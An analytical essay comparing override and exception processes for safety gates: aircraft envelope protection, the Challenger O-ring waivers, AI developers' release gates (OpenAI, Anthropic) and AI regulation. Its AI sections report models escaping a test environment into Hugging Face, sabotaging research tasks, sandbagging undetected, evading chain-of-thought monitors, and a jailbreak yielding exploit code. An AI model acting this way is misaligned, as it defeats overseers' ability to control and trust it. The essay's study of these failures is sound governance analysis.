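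In another case, an A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008, killing seven people. The crew were carrying out low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude, unaware that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators also cited the crew's lack of training for such flights. The crew would have had little reason to fly so slowly so close to the sea if they had not been counting on the protection.

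Even the manufacturer can be mistaken about when a protection applies. The Flight Test Safety Committee talk describes an A330 that crashed on a test flight at Toulouse after Airbus's pilots engaged the autopilot in a steep climb. The autopilot switched to the mode that levels the aircraft at a chosen altitude, and Airbus had not realised that this mode had no angle-of-attack protection.

### What accident rates can show

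Airbus reports that the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection have 89% fewer accidents from loss of control in flight. The talk compares Airbus's own aircraft up to about 2010. The fatal accident rate fell steeply for its fly-by-wire models and stayed roughly flat for its older wide-body models.

Both comparisons suggest that modern fly-by-wire aircraft are safer, but neither isolates the effect of hard limits. Airbus's list of protected aircraft includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the 89% figure covers both kinds. Newer aircraft also tend to have better displays, engines and terrain warnings, and airlines have improved their training over the same decades.

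A fair test would compare hard and soft limits on aircraft of the same age flying similar routes, but there are too few accidents to compare. Suppose one design has a true rate of one fatal loss-of-control accident per 100 million flights and the other has two. After 100 million flights each, there would be about a 39% chance that the safer design had at least as many accidents as the other.

Regulators have not chosen between hard and soft limits. An industry safety recommendation, SKYbrary's *SE040*, calls for new aircraft to have protections "using hard or soft limits". The FAA does not require a load limiter, but if a manufacturer fits one, the limiter must leave enough room to manoeuvre. Airbus's accident record is therefore a reason to have envelope protection, but only a weak reason to prefer Airbus's hard limits.

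### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter combines firm limits with several ways around them. Its designers capped the angle of attack at about 25 degrees because tests showed that the aircraft lost directional stability at about 29. In one test it entered a *deep stall*, stable at a very high angle of attack, and the software limits left the pilot without enough control to escape. The pilot recovered with a special parachute. The engineers then added a switch that gives the pilot direct control of the tail, which instructors later used to teach recovery.

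In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control. By 2020 the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In one case, a student had passed out during a hard turn and was diving toward the ground while the instructor shouted over the radio.

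A pilot can cancel the manoeuvre by holding a switch on the stick. The engineers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so.

In 1999, when Airbus was considering an automatic escape from terrain for what became the A380, Rogers called the idea "unconscionable" if the pilot could not override it. Terrain alarms sometimes sound because the altimeter has picked up another aircraft below, and an automatic climb at that moment could cause a collision. The F-16 avoids this problem with a switch that lets the pilot cancel the automatic maneuver. The switch reduces safety only slightly, because the pilots who most need the system are unconscious or have lost track of the ground, and are unlikely to cancel it.

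### From the cockpit to an AI release

The best argument for letting a pilot override a limit is that nobody else can decide in time. A crew heading for a mountain has seconds, so it can't ask a regulator to confirm that the limit is wrong. OpenAI had almost four weeks between announcing its concerns about GPT-6 Astra and releasing the model, which is long enough for a developer to consult someone outside the company.

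Pilots are also likely to die with their passengers if they recklessly override a limit, and they gain nothing from the risk. An executive who releases a dangerous model, however, may profit while strangers suffer most of the harm. Rogers's case for trusting the person in charge is therefore weaker for an AI company, even if the executive is just as competent and well-meaning.

When an airliner's sensors disagree in flight, someone or something must keep flying it, so Airbus's computers give the crew more control. A model, however, can stay unreleased while engineers repair a broken test. Unless defenders urgently need the model, the only harm is delay, so bad data is a weaker objection to a hard release gate than to a hard flight limit.

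In other respects, AI developers are at a disadvantage compared with Airbus. Test pilots can find the edge of the flight envelope by approaching it gradually at a safe height, and then set the limit a measured distance inside it. Nobody can find the point at which a model becomes catastrophic by releasing increasingly dangerous models. A hard threshold for AI will therefore be less exact, which raises the chance that it blocks a safe model or passes a harmful one.

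AI tests can fail together, much as the frozen sensors near Bilbao did, so agreement between several evaluations is reassuring only if they could fail for different reasons. Every test on the weakened browser that Astra first attacked would have overstated the model's ability in the same way, however many were run. A test by a separate team on separately built software is worth more than repeating the first test.

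How soon people learn of a failure also matters. Boeing asked the FAA to require that the A380's high-speed protections fail no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, as on the 777. The FAA accepted once in 1,000 hours because the A380 alerts its crew to the failure and the flight manual has instructions for what to do next. By the same reasoning, a developer could tolerate a less reliable test if its failures were immediately obvious. A test that stops working unnoticed is more dangerous because engineers may take risks while trusting a protection that no longer works, as the Perpignan crew did.

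## Overrides under schedule and competitive pressure

NASA's space shuttle managers had months to consider a known fault in the booster rockets, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to override a limit. The managers recorded a formal exception for the fault before each launch. On 28 January 1986 it destroyed *Challenger* 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. These decisions are unusually well documented because a Presidential Commission could demand NASA's papers and question the people who had signed them.

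### The launch constraint on the booster seals

NASA assembled each shuttle booster from segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. By the end of 1982, tests had shown that the joint could flex under pressure and leave the backup too loose to work. NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The shuttle programme's rules required most systems to survive a failure, so the joint needed a waiver.

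The Presidential Commission (1986) found that L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials indicated in interviews that NASA had approved it so the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, had assumed that the backup ring would still work in most cases. The waiver did not mention this assumption, so later readers could not check whether it still held.

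In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a shuttle booster that had flown in April. Hot gas had eroded the first O-ring, which had never sealed, by 0.171 inches and the backup by 0.032 inches. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that the first ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint applied until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

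Mulloy then waived the constraint before every launch. The same person had therefore imposed the gate and could lift it. These are the six flights between the constraint and *Challenger*'s last launch:

| Flight | Launch date | What engineers found in the booster joints afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on one nozzle ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in two places on one nozzle ring |
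| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | Nothing |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion of one nozzle ring; gas had passed two rings between segments |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion of both nozzle rings; gas had passed one |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion of a nozzle ring and a ring between segments; gas had passed the other nozzle ring |

Heat or gas reached the rings on five of the six flights, so nobody could reasonably have concluded that the problem would not recur. Mulloy told the Commission that the waivers were instead based on whether the latest damage fell within NASA's experience and earlier tests. That standard was easier to meet, and it became easier with each damaged ring because the damage added to NASA's experience.

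The safe returns were also weak evidence. With a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight, all six would still have come back safely 53% of the time.

The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but *Challenger* failed at a field joint, where workers at the launch site connected two segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why a failed prediction for the nozzle joint hadn't cast doubt on the similar prediction for the field joint. Mulloy replied that engineers blamed the nozzle joint failure on a low-pressure leak test that could miss a bad seal, and that the field joints already had a higher-pressure test. But the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joint in two steps, the share of flights with ring problems at that joint rose from 12% to 56%, then 88%.

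### Who was not told

NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. According to the Presidential Commission, neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final readiness review, knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Headquarters officials had heard about the damage itself. At a briefing in August 1985, they were told that the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks.

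In January 1986 a Thiokol manager certified that *Challenger*'s boosters were ready, and Mulloy signed the endorsement. Neither document mentioned the O-rings, and neither did the several inches of paper from the other readiness reviews.

On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. The rings had never been colder than 53°F on any earlier flight. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers advised Marshall by teleconference not to launch below 53°F, but their management overruled them. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute, although Reinartz's deputy had recommended telling him. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody thought to invite a safety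 representative to the call.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed decision-makers would have launched. The waivers were on record the whole time, but Aldrich and Moore never saw them.

### How exceptions became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as a case of misconduct but changed her mind after reading NASA's documents. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) argues that the Commission misunderstood the waivers. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review rather than a halt, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place, so Mulloy was following the rules.

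Vaughan found that the same sequence of decisions recurred across launches. Engineers found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew again, and the successful flight became a precedent for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a process in which departures from safety norms become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

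Schedule pressure influenced decisions through ordinary priorities. One booster manager told Vaughan that faulty parachutes took up far more time than the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to replace, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. Information was also lost as it moved up the levels of review. Engineers argued for days at the lowest level, but by the top level their analysis had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes.

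Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that calling the launch a mistake hides the choices people made. NASA had cut spending on safety testing, and nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. Allinson also cites Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, who pointed out that the rings were not designed to erode, so partial erosion was a sign that the design had failed, not proof of a safety margin. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated about 1 in 100 from past performance.

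Vaughan and Allinson disagree more about blame than about what happened. Vaughan defends the procedure too strongly in one respect, because NASA's rules required Marshall to send the launch constraint to the programme manager and it never did. But if she is broadly right, sincere people reviewed the evidence, recorded and signed their reasons, and still approved a launch that ended in disaster. That is more worrying for overridable gates than deliberate wrongdoing would be, because choosing more honest managers would not have helped much. It might have helped to compare each flight with the original design instead of with the previous flight.

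Knowing about the problem did not stop it from recurring. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam debris struck it during launch. *System Effects* recounts that the investigators traced both accidents to the same organisational causes, including the normalisation of deviance.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

AI companies have no accident report of this kind, so outsiders have to judge their gates from published policies, press statements and the documents released with each model. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level.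 These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. If Midas is right, OpenAI overrode its own gate without recording an exception, and may have broken a California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI said it had complied and that Midas had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. Midas argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead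 published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model's test results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) leaves open whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this, so it relied on substitutes. The card describes the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

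OpenAI's experts may have been right about the model, but the company applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of skill, yet it went without the safeguards because it lacked proof of autonomy. Applying the cautious standard to both would probably have triggered the safeguards, even under OpenAI's own reading of the rule.

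Two other findings in the card make the choice look riskier. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate as a formal safeguard. The testing group Apollo Research found that the model was better than human experts at sabotaging AI research tasks, and warned that such results may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI made that kind of argument about autonomy, although it also reported signs that the model had little inclination to misbehave.

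### The July question that OpenAI did not answer

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that models that had worked on their own for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, but after it OpenAI could no longer apply the reason it gave in February to the newer models.

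Johnston also agreed with Calvin that, on a plain reading, the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt its development. But Johnston acknowledged some room for dispute, because the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

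OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI may have had a good argument that the model fell short of Critical. But without a published decision, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had passed the gate, staff had overridden it, or no one had applied it.

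### Did the gate hold for Astra?

OpenAI handled Astra much more openly. On 7 August it told the public that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. NASA's top shuttle managers, by contrast, had not heard of the O-ring constraint after six months.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The new controls added about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer than two weeks, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

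OpenAI acknowledges that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed to the pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but OpenAI was already under intense public scrutiny when the Critical finding came.

The rule on development is also looser than it looks, because the halt can end as soon as OpenAI has specified the safeguards and controls a Critical model needs. If OpenAI had done this by 7 August, it could let work that met the standard continue. If it hadn't, and Astra was already Critical, the partial pause fell short of the rule. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September don't give a date for this step, so they don't show whether the pause complied.

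In support of the release, OpenAI could show improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

However, monitoring models' written reasoning had become a less dependable safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

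OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to behave well and uses monitoring as a backup. The shuttle's second O-ring was also a backup, but cold weather stiffened both rings. A model that had learned to hide bad aims might similarly defeat both protections by looking well behaved in training and harmless to the monitors. OpenAI replies that the evasion appeared largely when testers asked for it, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair argument that Astra is safer than its predecessor, but it doesn't show that the two protections would fail independently.

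On this evidence, the release gate held. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for almost four weeks and released it with stronger protections than it had in early August. The development gate held only partly, or at least OpenAI has not shown that it held fully. Neither gate was tested in the hardest case, where leaders want to go ahead and the rule forbids it, because OpenAI's leaders concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

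### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A developer can also override a gate by amending it. This is potentially more powerful than granting an exception, which lets one model through and leaves a record that the model failed. An amendment lets later models through as well, and the record shows only that they passed.

Anthropic publishes a log of its policy changes, which makes them easier to study. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard, called ASL-3, that it required for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Before the change, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Afterward, it excluded all insiders compromised by a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic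 released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the weapons danger the company had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft, and that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model anyway.

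The argument is plausible, but a single thief could publish the weights, which would give any number of people an unguarded model. The argument also doesn't depend on anything Anthropic says it learned in May, so the company could have made it in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered.

The February 2026 amendment went much further by removing the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in the lead. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, describe a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

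Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that it had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive on a closer reading. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used its escape clause, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They preferred the last option because relying on the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate the danger its models added. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

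Williams and Freund's three options leave out a middle course, in which Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment that it was confident of honouring. They suggest one such commitment themselves, requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a set capability level. They reasonably praise openness, but amending a commitment openly still removes the protection it gave.

The safeguards that Anthropic kept are also less reassuring for future models. In March 2025 the company added the threshold on helping moderately resourced states build weapons of mass destruction, and it required safeguards beyond ASL-3 for models that crossed it. It later struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so. Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for the nearest equivalent threshold, applied to more kinds of use. The policy now lists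 security against more capable thieves as a recommendation for the whole industry.

The pause commitment had also weakened in stages. The first policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in 2024, widened this into the escape clause about competitors with weaker safeguards. The third dropped the pause altogether. As in Vaughan's account of the O-rings, each version started from the one before. Unlike Marshall, Anthropic published each step and gave its reasons, so critics could respond.

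### Telling a justified change from a concession

A rule that nobody may change will eventually be wrong, so loosening a rule does not prove bad faith. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its own safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". By that standard, a company is justified in loosening a rule when it has learned something about the danger or the safeguard, but not when it only wants to avoid the burden of complying.

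When a company loosens a rule, timing is the evidence outsiders most often have about why, but its strength is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a loosened rule is initially as likely to be a justified change as a concession to pressure, and 80% of concessions come in the last two weeks before the rule would apply. If justified changes are spread evenly over the year, only about 4% fall in those two weeks, so a change made then is about 95% likely to be a concession. But careful companies also reread a rule when they are about to use it. If 40% of justified changes come in the last two weeks, the probability of a concession falls to 67%.

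The May 2025 timing is therefore suspicious but not conclusive. The most useful evidence would show whether Anthropic already met the old standard on 13 May. If it did, the amendment made no practical difference to Claude Opus 4, and pressure to release the model is a poor explanation for the change. Otherwise, the amendment had the same effect as an override. Drafts showing when someone first proposed the change would also help, as would any objections from the security staff.

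To assess the February 2026 amendment, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic had a model, released or not, that would have triggered a pause or stronger safeguards under the old policy. If it did, the company was lifting a gate that a model had just reached, rather than revising a promise about the future.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might be the easiest to resolve. Training materials, meeting notes or earlier decisions could show whether OpenAI's staff understood the rule to require long-range autonomy before they tested the model or settled on that reading afterwards. A company that changes its mind after seeing the results may still be right, but it should call the change an amendment rather than a clarification.

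Outsiders rarely get such documents. Vaughan could check the Commission's account against more than 122,000 pages of NASA records because the Commission had the power to obtain them. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand. The company has also promised an independent review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review will not assess whether its decisions were sound. A similar review of NASA in 1985 should have caught Marshall's failure to report the constraint, but on Vaughan's account it would have found that the waivers themselves followed the rules.

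## Exceptions to release gates in law and regulation

A law can stop a developer from rewriting the rule behind a release gate and can require a record of exceptions that outsiders can see. A company can't reliably do either for itself. Few laws yet do both for AI. Neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires a licence before a developer releases a general-purpose model, so public rules mostly enforce the developer's own gate or let a government withdraw a model afterwards. The closest thing to a public log of AI exceptions covers US government agencies' own use of AI. Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for much longer.

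| Rule | Who can make an exception or lift the block | On what test | For how long | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU exception for high-risk AI systems | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | A limited period, while the normal assessment continues | The European Commission and other member states |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | No exceptions, but the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | The developer's own criteria | Until the developer reassesses the model | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
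| California and New York laws | No exceptions, but the developer can amend its framework | The developer must publish a justification | Until the next amendment | The public, with redactions |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | No published standard | Until the Secretary changes the terms | The company; journalists obtained the letters |
| US agencies' use of high-impact AI | The agency's chief AI officer | The requirement would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Renewed each year | The White House budget office; a public summary |
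| US autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No stated limit | Congressional defence committees |
| Nuclear plant, emergency action | A licensed senior operator at the plant | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | The emergency | The regulator within an hour; later the public |
| Nuclear plant, emergency licence amendment | The regulator | No significant hazard, and a shutdown or loss of output without it | A fixed number of days, if temporary | The public |

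### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models that many systems are built on. A *high-risk* system, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a *conformity assessment* before anyone sells or uses it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy and human oversight.

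Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a system before the assessment is complete, but only if the authority concludes that the system meets those requirements. The exception therefore relaxes the procedure for proving that a system is safe enough but keeps the standard. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. If any of them objects and the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

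In an urgent case, Article 46 allows police and civil protection authorities to use a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it produced. That is a reasonable remedy for a list of suspects nobody has acted on, but it comes too late if officers have already made arrests. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the requirements for most high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2027, so authorities have had little opportunity to use this exception.

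The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, contains the nearest thing to a release gate for the most capable general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following it. Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it. The wording allows no exceptions, but developers write and apply the criteria themselves, so they can still override the gate in practice.

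The code requires a better record than most company policies do. The developer must send a report justifying its decision to proceed to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report must describe how the developer made the decision and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. NASA's 1983 waiver for the shuttle's booster seals left out the assumption it depended on.

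Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, then ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It may first open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. These measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

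For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. If keeping a model on the market against the Commission's wishes were worth $100 million to the company, that fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above one in six.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's published promises legally binding. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to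 release a model or use it extensively in-house.

The law lets developers set their own thresholds. A company that adopts a hard block must obey it, but one whose framework gives its chief executive the final decision complies by letting that person decide. The wording of a framework therefore matters legally, as OpenAI found in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and company lawyers have a reason to prefer permissive wording such as "may consider" to binding wording such as "will".

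SB 53 gives no state official the power to waive a framework. A developer can amend its own framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In principle, it could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and explain the change four weeks later, too late for the public to object before the release.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A single fine would not deter a large developer on its own, since it would take away at most 1% of the gain from a release worth $100 million. A court finding that the company had broken its own safety rules could cost it far more in lost customers.

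New York came closer to a hard block. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after she and legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The final law resembles California's. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

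The original ban would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable, regardless of what the developer's framework allowed. But "unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer might not have learned what it meant until after a release. The final version is easier to follow but protects the public less if a developer sets its thresholds badly.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used a law written for other purposes to block two models that Anthropic had already released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

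On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

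The concern turned out to be based on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it had compared, so others could try to repeat the test.

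The government based its case for export controls partly on Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised them. A regulator may reasonably act faster against a company it doesn't trust. But a company can fix a flaw in a safeguard more easily than it can prove it is trustworthy, so it's unclear when a block imposed for lack of trust should end.

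### Whether the government had the power

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals of every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

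The main legal question is whether answering a user's prompt exports anything. Under US export rules, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had explained that the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release.

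Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give away the technology through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on them. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules exclude finished programs from this kind of export. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

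### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

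According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the final letter set out what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. None of the commitments is a test that a model can pass or fail, so another developer couldn't learn from the letter how to avoid a similar order.

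Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Since the old safeguards had prompted the suspension, it is unclear how much the suspension improved them. The agreement to share future models and safeguards with government testers before release may matter more than the filter.

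The order showed that an outside party can, within hours, impose a block that the developer cannot lift. But the government acted three days after the release, although it had helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand. A block before the release would not have disrupted any customers. The government also kept the order secret, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and the public could read its terms only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute and grounded in technical facts. Companies prefer predictable rules, but anyone who worries that officials might block a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one should want them too.

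### Waivers for US government AI

Federal agencies have a more orderly system for exceptions. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the AI.

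An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a specific use, but can't delegate the decision to a more junior official. The officer must assess the risks of the particular system and put the decision in writing. The memorandum allows a waiver if following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or if it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The first justification is easier to defend because the exception itself reduces risk. The second lets an agency accept more risk to keep its work going, and depends heavily on what the agency considers critical.

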